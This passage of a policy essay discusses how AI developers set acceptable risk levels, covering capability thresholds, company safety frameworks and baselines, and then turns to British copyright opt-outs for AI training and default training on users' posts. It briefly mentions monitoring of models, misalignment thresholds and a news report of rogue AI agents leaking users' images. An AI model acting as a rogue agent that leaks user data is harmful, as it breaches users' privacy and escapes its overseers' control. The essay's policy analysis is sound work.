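A company that sets only capability thresholds still accepts some risk. Suppose a model can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, and its developer decides to release it once filters stop 99% of attempts to get that help. Suppose 100 people a year seriously try, and one in a thousand of those who get past the filters goes on to kill a large number of people. On average one person a year gets past, so the yearly chance of an attack is about one in a thousand. With filters that stop 99.9%, it would be one in 10,000. These figures are invented, but any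 real standard for filters also implies some level of accepted risk. A developer that settles for 99% accepts ten times the risk it would at 99.9%, perhaps without anyone at the company having worked it out.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to harm, and set its capability threshold where the risk would become too high. When they wrote, companies seemed to ask mainly whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. Thresholds set this way can be too lax, but they can also be too strict if few people are able or willing to misuse an ability that is dangerous in principle.

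Koessler and colleagues still recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model or start a large training run, because testers can measure what a model does much more reliably than anyone can estimate the probability of a disaster.

### Three trade-offs

Somebody still has to choose the acceptable level, and Koessler and colleagues describe three trade-offs in that choice. The most basic is how much harm to risk for how much benefit. Maritime regulators based their ratio on aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They estimated how much benefit aviation produces for each death, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. This method would work badly for AI because revenue leaves out benefits such as basic scientific discoveries. A ratio of total benefits to total deaths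 also ignores who receives the benefits and who bears the risk. A model's customers and shareholders may receive most of the benefits, while the risk of a pandemic falls on everyone, including people who have never used the model.

Companies and regulators must also decide how much a company should spend to reduce a risk. Many industries have a maximum level of risk that operators may not exceed, however expensive it is to stay below it. Below that limit, operators must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth, a rule known as "as low as reasonably practicable". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Whether that is too much depends partly on how much danger the monitoring removes, which researchers can study. But it also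 depends on how much a company owes to strangers its product might harm.

The remaining trade-off arises because risk estimates can be too high or too low. A strict limit will sometimes hold back a harmless model, and a lax one will sometimes let a dangerous model through. Koessler and colleagues think it prudent to allow a larger margin of safety where the harm would be worse or harder to reverse.

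They also say that a criterion for accepting risk may reflect a particular ethical view, which people rarely make explicit. A limit on probability and severity draws mainly on the idea of maximising overall welfare. Requiring the consent of the people exposed to a risk puts their rights first. American oil and gas facilities face stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, which reflects concern for especially vulnerable people. A company that adopts one of these criteria because it is standard practice takes a side in a moral dispute, even if nobody there realises it.

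### Borrowing limits from aviation and nuclear power

Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and AI companies could do the same. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider an individual member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

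The aviation limit is one in a billion per hour, so it can't be compared directly with a limit of one in a million per year. For a machine that runs day and night, the aviation limit adds up to about 1 in 114,000 a year, which is more lenient than one in a million. AI also has no obvious equivalent of a flight-hour. If a billion people each used a chatbot for one hour a year, a limit of one in a billion per hour of use would allow an average of one catastrophe a year.

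The nuclear limits apply to a single person's risk, so the number of deaths they allow depends on how many people are exposed. If 10,000 people living near a power station each faced the maximum risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected toll would be one death a year. If an AI model exposed all 8 billion people to that risk, the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year.

The total risk a limit allows also depends on which hazards it covers. American rocket launches used to have three separate limits of 30 in a million, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is roughly the same total. An AI company that set separate one-in-a-million limits for pathogens, cyberattacks and loss of control would be accepting up to three in a million overall.

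Even a company that wanted to copy an existing limit on risk would have to choose which one. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable yearly probabilities ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Regulators agree much more about the risk to an individual, and many use a limit of one in a million a year. So many seem to have copied each other that this figure may be partly a convention, and like other conventions it makes regulation predictable. But its popularity among regulators doesn't show that the people exposed to a new danger ought to accept that level of risk.

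### Two risks with the same expected deaths

If each of 8 billion people independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being killed by AI this year, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. If there is instead a one-in-a-million chance that AI kills everybody, the expected number is also 8,000.

| | Independent risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's yearly risk | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
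| Expected deaths per year | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Likely deaths this year | Between 7,700 and 8,300 | None |
| Chance that nobody dies this year | Practically zero | 99.9999% |
| Chance that everyone dies within a century | Practically zero | About 1 in 10,000 |

A limit on individual risk or on expected deaths would treat the independent risks and the shared risk as equal. Many people would still think the shared risk worse, because if everyone dies there are no survivors to rebuild and no later generations. Others could reasonably prefer the shared risk, because over a century it would probably kill no one, while the independent risks would almost certainly kill about 800,000 people. Which is worse depends on how much weight to give to people who do not yet exist, and on whether the near-certain loss of some lives is better than a tiny chance of losing all of them.

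A mistake about the independent risks would also be easier to discover than a mistake about the shared risk. If the independent risks were really ten times higher than estimated, 80,000 people would die in the first year and the mistake would be obvious. If the shared risk were really one in a thousand a year, a thousand times the estimate, there would still be a 90% chance of getting through a century without a disaster, so a good safety record would be only weak evidence that the estimate was right.

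Some regulators treat large accidents as disproportionately bad. The Dutch nuclear limit allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, and 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. Every tenfold increase in deaths requires a hundredfold reduction in probability. If an AI regulator extended this formula to the death of everyone alive, the limit would be about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year, and no one could show that a model met it. The formula reflects a recognisable moral attitude to large accidents, but it was not designed for human extinction.

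### What the companies have committed themselves to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For stating a risk tolerance (the maximum risk a company will accept), Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%. The other nine companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA) scored below 10%.

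Some companies said how severe a harm they had in mind. xAI's policy referred to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But none of the twelve companies combined a severity with a probability. No developer can reduce the chance of such events to zero, so a company that gives only a severity has not said how much risk it will accept. None explained how it had set its risk tolerance, and nearly all scored zero for consulting outsiders about it.

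These grades reflect what the policies contain, not how the companies behave or whether their commitments are good. A company could have earned marks for stating that it accepted a one-in-ten yearly chance of catastrophe. That disclosure would still have been useful, because it would have given the public a specific figure to object to.

Anthropic has since moved further from a fixed limit. In May 2025, version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised that if a model needed safeguards that were not ready, the company would act promptly to "reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version had gone further by committing Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

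Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains that the old approach aimed to keep the risk from the company's own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic now argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society, and that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It therefore separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Every three to six months it must publish a report explaining whether and why the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and another official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, usually make the final decision. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it promises to delay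 development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also aims to follow its recommendations for the industry where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

The person who led the rewrite defended it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The author points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. But the author also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself to pause even if other developers didn't.

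OpenAI's policy may also change. In August 2026 the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections, including testing models in isolated environments and monitoring their behaviour. These measures lower the risk, but OpenAI still has to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

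Stelling and colleagues assessed a Google DeepMind policy that linked its capability thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened" or "severe". The company set no acceptance criteria for misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, because it regarded its thresholds for misalignment as exploratory.

Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory must set out and justify how it will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable, normally by defining measurable tiers of model capability. It must also leave a safety margin, and it may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. However, the Code sets no maximum probability, so two companies could follow the same procedure and accept risks that differ a hundredfold.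 It would be up to the EU's AI Office to object to their reasons.

### Added risk and the choice of baseline

People could already make weapons and attack computer networks before AI could help them, so it makes sense to ask how much risk a model adds. Koessler and colleagues favour this approach for existing dangers. They want the increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But the result depends on the baseline, the situation the developer compares its model with.

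Suppose that before AI the yearly chance of a devastating engineered pandemic was 10 in 10,000, that each new model adds 1 in 10,000, and that a company will not release a model that adds more than 2 in 10,000. If its baseline is the world just before each release, every model passes, and after ten releases the yearly chance has doubled. If the company keeps the same estimates and limit but uses the world before AI as its baseline, the third model fails.

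Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models and a terrorist needs only one of them. Withdrawing any one model would not reduce the risk, so each company can truthfully say its own model adds none, even if the five together have doubled it.

Several companies have used baselines of this kind. The policies that Stelling and colleagues examined allowed Anthropic and OpenAI to consider competitors' practices when judging whether their own safeguards were adequate. Meta's commitment to stop development applied only to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

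The companies have a serious defence. If equivalent models are already available, a developer that holds one back deprives its users of the benefits and may protect nobody. Anthropic's current policy also restricts the company's use of this argument. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, compare its safeguards with those of its competitors, and report what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must approve the report.

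Even so, the choice of baseline is a substantive moral question, because it decides whether a company is responsible only for the difference it makes by itself or also for its share of a danger that several companies create together. Under the substitution test, a baseline that includes competitors' models allows developers to release more and exposes the public to more danger than a baseline without AI would. A company that gives up the lenient baseline while all its competitors keep it will lose business. That is a good argument for a rule that binds them all, but it does not give the people exposed a reason to accept the total risk. Koessler and colleagues add that if developers also count the models they expect their rivals to release, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

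### What experts think about setting thresholds

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Most of those invited belonged to a network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and 166 (43.8%) of the 379 took part in autumn 2024.

| Statement | Average score |
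|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies should both set them | −0.03 |
| Panels that include affected people and other groups should set them | 1.08 |
| Risk thresholds should rest on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| They should rest on limits from other industries | 0.61 |
| They should rest on weighing costs against benefits | 0.59 |
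| They should rest on the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving | −0.02 |

The experts were much surer that companies should not set thresholds alone than about how to justify a threshold. Three methods of justification got almost the same lukewarm support, and 32.2% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. People from the private sector were on average neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others mildly favoured it (0.70). But the sample included relatively few people from companies, and the survey had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea.

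Respondents wanted input from academic institutions (1.43) more than from the people most at risk (1.04) or the general public (0.66). Some worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. That concern is a good reason to have experts estimate how likely a disaster is, but not to let them decide how much danger other people should have to accept.

### Limits on a risk that is hard to estimate

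In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argue that AI developers are undermining existing limits on risk. Since the Cold War, regulators have judged nuclear and defence systems against established risk thresholds. Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of replacing these methods with vague terms of their own, and of using a supposed arms race to justify lower standards, particularly for military uses. They believe that the acceptable level of harm to human life should be decided through democratic deliberation.

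Developers reply that they cannot estimate the risks well enough to apply a fixed limit. They have a point, because there have been few accidents to learn from and nobody fully understands why AI systems fail. Even capability thresholds are becoming harder to apply. Anthropic (2026) reported in its log of policy changes that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The surveyed experts agreed that the lack of reliable methods was a problem (average score 1.23), but on average they neither agreed nor disagreed (0) that risk thresholds should therefore be left out of a strict rule.

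Because risk estimates are unreliable, a company has good reason not to base the release of a model automatically on a number, but it should still say how much risk it would accept. A driver whose speedometer may be wrong by ten miles an hour can still know that the limit is 30, and ought to keep the needle near 20. A more troubling objection is that a published limit would tempt a company to produce estimates just below it, which would falsely reassure the public. The experts thought it likely that companies would play down risks in this way (1.44). Having outsiders make or check the estimates would help.

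Khlaaf and West's argument works best where AI takes over part of a system that already has a risk limit. A crash is just as dangerous to passengers when the faulty component is a language model, so an aircraft manufacturer that cannot show the model meets the one-in-a-billion standard should keep it out of the flight controls. But a general-purpose chatbot that might help someone make a pathogen has no established limit, so someone has to choose one. A yearly limit of 1 in 100 would allow a thousand times the risk of a limit of 1 in 100,000, and companies can currently choose the limit without asking the people exposed to that risk.

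## Britain's proposal to let AI train on creative works unless owners object

In December 2024 the British government proposed letting developers copy creative works to train AI unless the owners had objected. Under this kind of arrangement, called an opt-out, silence counts as permission. Asking every novelist, photographer and songwriter whose work is online would be slow and expensive, but a developer can at least ask individual owners for permission, whereas it cannot ask eight billion people whether they accept the risk from its next model.

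### How the government dropped its preferred option

Copyright lets the owner of a creative work control who may copy it. One exception in British law, added in 2014, allows copying for data mining, which means using software to find patterns in large amounts of material, but only for non-commercial research. A company that copies novels in Britain to train a commercial model therefore generally needs a licence. The companies behind the largest models mostly train them in other countries, under other copyright laws.

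The government's consultation ran until 25 February 2025 and offered four options. The table's last column shows how many respondents preferred each, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Option | If the owner says nothing | If the owner refuses | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the law as it is | Developer needs a licence | Developer may not copy | 10% |
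| Strengthen copyright | Developer needs a licence | Developer may not copy | 81% |
| Broad exception for data mining | Developer may copy | Developer may copy | Fewest of the four |
| Exception with an opt-out | Developer may copy | Developer may not copy | 3% |

Strengthening copyright would mostly have meant requiring developers to disclose what they used and making existing rights easier to enforce. Under either new exception, developers could copy only works they could lawfully access, such as public web pages.

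The government originally preferred the exception with an opt-out. It wanted owners to control their work and be able to charge for it, and developers to have easy, lawful access to large amounts of material. An opt-out seemed to offer something to both sides, and it would have brought Britain closer to EU law. RELX, which publishes journals and sells analytical tools, thought an opt-out with the right safeguards could reconcile the two sides.

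Most of the 11,520 responses reflected the views of copyright owners and the creative industries, and many people sent versions of template letters. The 3% figure is therefore a poor measure of public opinion. But the respondents included many of the people whose silence would have counted as permission, and they overwhelmingly opposed the proposal.

Meanwhile, as Parliament debated the Data (Use and Access) Bill, the House of Lords tried to require developers to disclose the copyrighted works they used for training. That attempt failed, but according to Mondaq's *Unfinished Works*, a concession got the bill passed, with a promise to publish a report and an economic impact assessment within nine months of the bill becoming law.

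The government published both on 18 March 2026, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said it no longer had a preferred option. The government cited respondents' strong views, gaps in the evidence, and rapid changes in AI and in the law abroad. It did not rule out a future exception. In Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*, Ed Newton-Rex, a commentator on AI and intellectual property, said the government was simply declining to make a decision.

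Andy Burnham became prime minister in July but had not set out a clear policy by October, when he convened a summit on AI and the creative industries, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit* (2026). The summit's draft "Manchester Principles" started from the idea that developers need owners' permission. Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries, spoke at the summit (Gumble, *UK Music Chief Executive Leads Conversations on AI and Government's Music Plan*, 2026). Four days later Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture, wrote to ask him which minister was in charge of the issue and when the government would publish its review of how creators can control their work online (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

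By 3 December the government had not formally ruled out an exception for commercial data mining, according to News Anyway's *Cambridge report finds UK creatives want AI firms forced to disclose training* (2026). Clementine Collett, the Cambridge researcher whose study prompted the article, said the technology industry was still lobbying for one.

### When silence can count as permission

Suppose one of the friends who have lunch at Imelda's Inn messages the others that Friday's lunch will be at 12:30 unless anyone objects. If nobody replies, she can fairly assume that they agree, because they know what she is proposing, can object with a one-word reply, and lose nothing that matters by refusing. But if one friend's phone is broken, she can't tell from his silence whether he agrees.

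Valid consent must be informed and free. If silence is to count as consent, people also need a workable way to refuse. Silence calls for particular care because both people who agree and people who never heard the question will stay silent.

Many copyright owners would not have known about the British scheme. Copyright covers personal letters and holiday photographs as well as novels, so almost everyone who has posted a picture online owns a copyright. A record company has lawyers to tell it when the law changes, but a retired teacher who posts poems on a blog probably doesn't. The exception would also have applied when a developer in Britain copied work by foreigners, so an illustrator in Brazil would have had to keep up with British copyright policy to know to object. A publicity campaign might have reached many British owners, but hardly everyone whose work could be copied.

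Owners also need to know what they are agreeing to. Developers disclose little about their training material, so creators often can't tell whether anyone has used their work. More than 90% of respondents wanted developers to disclose their sources, and the government intended to combine the opt-out with disclosure measures. However, disclosure after a model has been trained comes too late for owners to refuse that use of their work.

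How free owners are to refuse depends on what they lose by refusing. The proposal set no penalty for objecting, but the method of objecting could still harm owners. If the signal that keeps out AI developers also keeps out search engines, a photographer who objects may lose the customers who find her through search. Engineers were still working on a standard that would let website owners treat AI developers and search engines differently.

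Creators may also have little freedom in their dealings with the companies they work with. In June 2026, 31 organisations representing musicians, songwriters and their managers complained that record labels and music publishers were opting creators into AI uses by default. They also complained that new contracts include AI clauses as a standard condition, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Irving Azoff’s Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups warning against ‘misuse’*. The record industry's trade body, the IFPI, replied that its members were suing infringers and developing licences that would bring money back to artists.

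A law requiring a licence in every case wouldn't solve this problem, because the copyright owner grants the licence, and the owner is often a company. Some of the people Collett consulted were worried about publishers that reportedly earn millions from AI deals that authors can't opt out of. By contrast, Bloomsbury is reportedly offering its authors a 20% royalty if they opt in.

### Copies that an owner cannot reach

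The most common way to refuse AI training is to put a file called robots.txt on a website, listing which automated programs may visit and which pages they may read. A newspaper can easily do this for its own site, but a freelance illustrator can't do it for the sites of magazines that publish their pictures.

Suppose 20 magazines legally display one of her pictures, and each has a 90% chance of posting the refusal she wants. If they decide independently, there is about an 88% chance that at least one won't post it, and a developer could then find a copy without a refusal attached. She could instead embed an objection in the image file, but platforms often strip such information from uploaded pictures.

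Many owners therefore wanted an objection to apply to a work wherever it appeared. The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents writers, illustrators and other creators, said that objecting would be a significant burden for individuals and impossible for large volumes of work. Developers preferred signals attached to a particular website, which their software can read as it collects material. They worried about having to check huge collections for objections that might arrive at any time. Joint works add another difficulty because a composer might object to the use of a song while the lyricist says nothing.

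Mondaq's *Where Are We On Copyright And AI In The UK?* suggests that the lack of reliable ways to register and enforce objections was probably the biggest obstacle to the plan.

Alina Trapova of University College London pointed out that lawmakers must also decide whether an objection can take effect after data mining has happened. A central register could keep a work out of future training runs, even if a developer had already copied it. But training adjusts a model's internal numbers in response to billions of examples, so removing the effect of one novel from a finished model is much harder than deleting a file. OpenAI objected that late refusals would force it to keep checking its data, removing works and retraining.

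That cost is a reason to ask owners before training begins, rather than to treat their earlier silence as agreement. A novelist who put a story online in 2012 without mentioning AI training didn't consent to it, because nobody had asked her.

Better technology could fix some of these faults, but it might also make the exception much less useful to developers. Several developers of large models told the government that the exception would have little effect if objecting became easy, presumably because so many owners would object that developers would still need licences for much of what they wanted. The creative industries feared that objecting would remain so difficult that few people would manage it, and the result would resemble the broad exception. In both forecasts, developers get a lot of free material only if many owners don't object, and the harder it is to object, the less an owner's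 silence shows about what the owner wants.

### Which parts are convention

How an owner signals a refusal is largely a convention. The robots.txt file could have had another name, and any wording would work if owners and developers both used it, though choosing among technical standards has its own difficulties. Whether a refusal covers one copy or every copy is more than a convention, because it determines whether the illustrator has to pursue 20 magazines or the developer has to recognise her picture wherever it appears.

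The rule about silence is also not a convention under the substitution test. If developers needed permission instead, and everyone followed that rule equally well, developers would pay more and have less material, and owners who never heard of the scheme would keep control of their work.

Whether developers must pay is a separate question from whether they need permission. An Indian government working paper from December 2025 proposed letting developers train on any lawfully accessible work without asking, but requiring them to pay owners through collecting societies. Under the British proposal, an owner could refuse or try to negotiate a fee, but an owner who stayed silent would get nothing. An author who mainly wants an income might prefer the Indian scheme, while one who objects to helping build a machine that imitates her would prefer the British one, provided she learned of it in time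 to refuse.

### The case that developers need no consent

Supporters of an exception can reply that all this matters only if developers need consent. Copyright has never given authors complete control. It protects an author's way of expressing something but not the facts or ideas, so a journalist may repeat facts that a rival uncovered. A critic may also quote a play without asking the playwright, and there are exceptions for teaching and libraries. Copyright began in Britain with a 1710 statute meant to encourage the writing of useful books, and lawmakers have repeatedly changed its terms as technology has changed. On this view, copyright is a bargain in which the public grants authors limited control over copying and gets more books in return.

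Developers argue that training takes only what copyright leaves free. A language model learns by predicting missing words and adjusting its internal numbers after each attempt. Any single work usually has little influence, and developers say that only learned patterns remain after training. In 2023 Anthropic told the US Copyright Office that it used works to analyse statistical relationships between words and concepts, and that this was unrelated to the works' expressive purpose. Computer Weekly's *UK copyright law unfit for protecting creative workers from AI* also covers Anthropic's argument in a court case that no developer could license enough text for a model like Claude at any price.

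People learn from published work too, and a novelist doesn't ask permission from every author who influenced her. The BioIndustry Association, which represents British life-science companies, argued that the right to analyse lawfully acquired information should be the same for a machine as for a human reader. Requiring permission would also rule out training on abandoned websites whose owners can't be found. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, warned that anything short of a broad exception would entrench the technology giants' advantage over small firms.

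This argument is serious, and it is strongest for uses that don't compete with the works. A model that searches medical papers for possible drugs takes information from them without replacing them. The UK Government is now considering a narrower exception for this kind of research.

The comparison with a human reader works less well for a commercial model that writes stories or songs. A novelist who learns from other novelists produces a few books in a lifetime, whereas a model can write for millions of customers and compete with everyone it learned from. Models also sometimes memorise parts of the works they are trained on. A Munich court held that an OpenAI model had memorised song lyrics, because it could output them, in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA. The High Court in London, however, found no evidence that the image generator Stable Diffusion contained copies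 of Getty Images' pictures. Getty has appealed, and the law firm Lewis Silkin does not expect a decision until 2027.

AI developers can clearly license a good deal of professional work, though perhaps not everything they now use. The musicians' organisations cited a count of 274 commercial agreements between copyright owners and AI developers across the creative industries. Among members of Britain's Independent Publishers' Guild, 39% had licensed content to AI companies or were in talks to do so.

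### A bargain can still be unfair

Even if copyright is a bargain that Parliament wrote, its terms are not all mere conventions that Parliament can rewrite however it likes. Some are conventional cutoffs. Copyright in a British novel lasts for 70 years after the author's death, and 69 would have done about as well. But a term of one year would leave authors' heirs much poorer and give readers free books much sooner.

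Someone who thinks copyright is a statutory bargain therefore has to ask whether its terms are fair to authors, developers and the public. This moral question replaces the one raised by the belief that authors naturally own what they write, which is whether developers are violating that right. If copyright is a bargain, an exception for AI training might be justified without anyone's consent, as the exception for quotation is. Its defenders would then have to argue for the terms, and couldn't use an author's silence as evidence that she had accepted them.

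Lawmakers might also owe something to people who relied on the old terms. When a photographer put her portfolio online in 2015, British law generally required commercial users to ask before copying it. If the law changes, she can withhold future work but can't undo her decision to publish in 2015. This argument has limits, because lawmakers have also changed the terms in authors' favour. In the 1990s Britain extended copyright from 50 years after the author's death to 70, including for books already in print.

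International treaties don't settle the matter either. They allow exceptions to copyright only in special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. The British Copyright Council argued that an opt-out would break this rule. But anyone applying the rule has to decide which interests are legitimate and how much prejudice is unreasonable.

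### The European opt-out

The European Union adopted an opt-out in its 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for data mining, including for commercial purposes, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. For online works, the reservation must be machine-readable. A separate exception covers scientific research. A Hamburg court has applied the opt-out rule to copying works to build a dataset for AI training, but courts have not settled much of the rule's scope.

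Under the AI Act, developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training material and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever they trained the models. British copyright owners can read these summaries too. But a summary doesn't have to list individual works, so a songwriter in Paris or London may still not find out whether a developer used her song.

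In October 2026 the European Commission was consulting on changes to EU copyright rules. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026), the Commission acknowledged that owners who opt out have trouble enforcing their refusals and getting paid. The ideas under discussion included a central register of objections and a right to payment. Another was to presume that a developer had used a work if it failed to meet its disclosure duties, unless it could prove otherwise.

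Copying the EU's rule would have simplified matters for companies operating in both Britain and the EU. But the European experience supports the worry that owners can have a legal right to refuse without a workable way to do it.

### What more economic evidence could settle

The British government has decided to gather more evidence before changing the law, and it has good reasons to be careful. American courts are dealing with more than 70 copyright cases about AI, and nobody knows how far they will allow unlicensed training. An exception would also be hard to reverse for works that developers had already used.

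Research could show how many owners would object under a given system, what objecting would cost a self-employed photographer, and how much licensing income creators would lose. It could also test the claim that an exception would bring investment to Britain. The UK Government doubts that an opt-out would decide where many companies invest, because they also consider energy costs, computing facilities and other countries' laws.

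Suppose, using invented figures, that the research found an exception would bring AI companies and their customers £2 billion a year and cost creators £500 million a year. The country would be £1.5 billion a year better off overall, and the winners could afford to compensate the creators in full. The figures would not show whether the winners owed creators that compensation, or whether money would be enough for an author who wanted to refuse.

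Or suppose the research found that creators would lose nothing, because nobody would have bought licences for most of the works. The case would then resemble Valentini's example of the family who borrow their neighbours' barbecue and return it undamaged. Readers who think the family did wrong will probably think the developers did too, and more figures on licensing income won't change their minds.

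The purpose of copyright determines how much economic evidence can settle. If copyright exists only to encourage useful work for the public's benefit, evidence about whether an exception would lead people to write less addresses most of the question. If authors also have a claim to decide what others do with their work, the same evidence addresses only part of it. The government has said that any reform must ensure owners can be "fairly rewarded", but an economic forecast can't establish what counts as fair.

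Researchers could study silence more directly by surveying a sample of owners who had not objected under the EU's rule. They could ask whether these owners knew about the rule, had tried to object, and would have agreed if asked. If most had never heard of the rule, nobody could honestly describe their silence as consent. If most knew and didn't mind, the opt-out would look much better, though it would still need to protect the minority who did mind.

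Disclosure doesn't need to wait for evidence about investment. *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan's petition to Parliament with more than 10,000 signatures, asked for a legal duty to disclose the copyrighted works used in training. The government replied in August 2026 that it would look at best practice as part of its review of creators' control over their work. Technology companies support greater openness in general but say that listing every work would be expensive, especially for small developers. As a compromise, some respondents to the consultation suggested that developers publish a list of their datasets and give more detail when an owner asks about a particular work. Owners need this information to enforce their existing rights, and they would need it just as much under an opt-out.

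## Training on people's posts and chats by default

Britain never enacted its opt-out for creative works, but AI developers already treat their users' silence as permission to train on what they write. Meta brought this practice to Europe in May 2025, when it set out to train on adults' public posts. Three months later, Anthropic announced that it would train on conversations with its chatbot, Claude, unless users turned a setting off.

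### Meta and Europeans' public posts

In mid-2024, Meta announced a plan to train AI on EU users' data, then postponed it for about a year. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the company wanted to start using past and future data from every adult on Facebook and Instagram in Europe on 27 May 2025, unless the person expressly objected. The plan covered public posts but not private messages. Users could object through an online form. Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, warned in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* that anyone who wanted to keep old posts out had to object before the end of May.

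*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares the privacy policies of six developers, including Meta. Meta sets no fixed limit on how long it keeps data. Its policy allows it to keep information for as long as it needs to provide its products, obey the law, or protect its own or other people's interests.

The Austrian privacy group noyb, led by the campaigner Max Schrems, sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter on 14 May and threatened to seek an injunction, according to Reuters' *Advocacy group threatens Meta with injunction over use of EU data* (2025). Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. One is consent, which noyb argued Meta should have sought. Meta replied that noyb was "wrong on the facts and the law" and that users had adequate ways to opt out,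 according to Malwarebytes' *Meta sent cease and desist letter over AI training*. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Legal complaint against Metas use of personal content for AI training*, filed with noyb, accused the company of deliberately making it cumbersome to opt out, with vague wording and deceptive design.

A German consumer association was the first to go to court. It asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction against Meta, because data is hard to retrieve once a model has learned from it. The court refused on 23 May. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing AI and found no less intrusive method that would be equally effective, according to Digital Watch's *German court allows Meta to use Facebook and Instagram data*. Mondaq adds that the judges considered the long notice Meta had given and users' right to object. They ruled for Meta even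 though they recognised that the posts might include sensitive information and data about children.

Lawyers and regulators disagreed about the ruling. The law firm Freshfields (2025) found it convincing and in line with the Irish regulator's views. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called it "unbelievable". Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, noted that Hamburg's commissioner remained critical. The ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts.

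Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* reports that, as of September 2026, Americans had no way to keep their conversations with Meta AI out of training, though people in Britain and the EU could still object through a form. Meta's newer agent, Muse, lets users turn training off, and Scripps News' *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* quotes Meta as promising that this also covers earlier conversations.

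### Anthropic's pop-up

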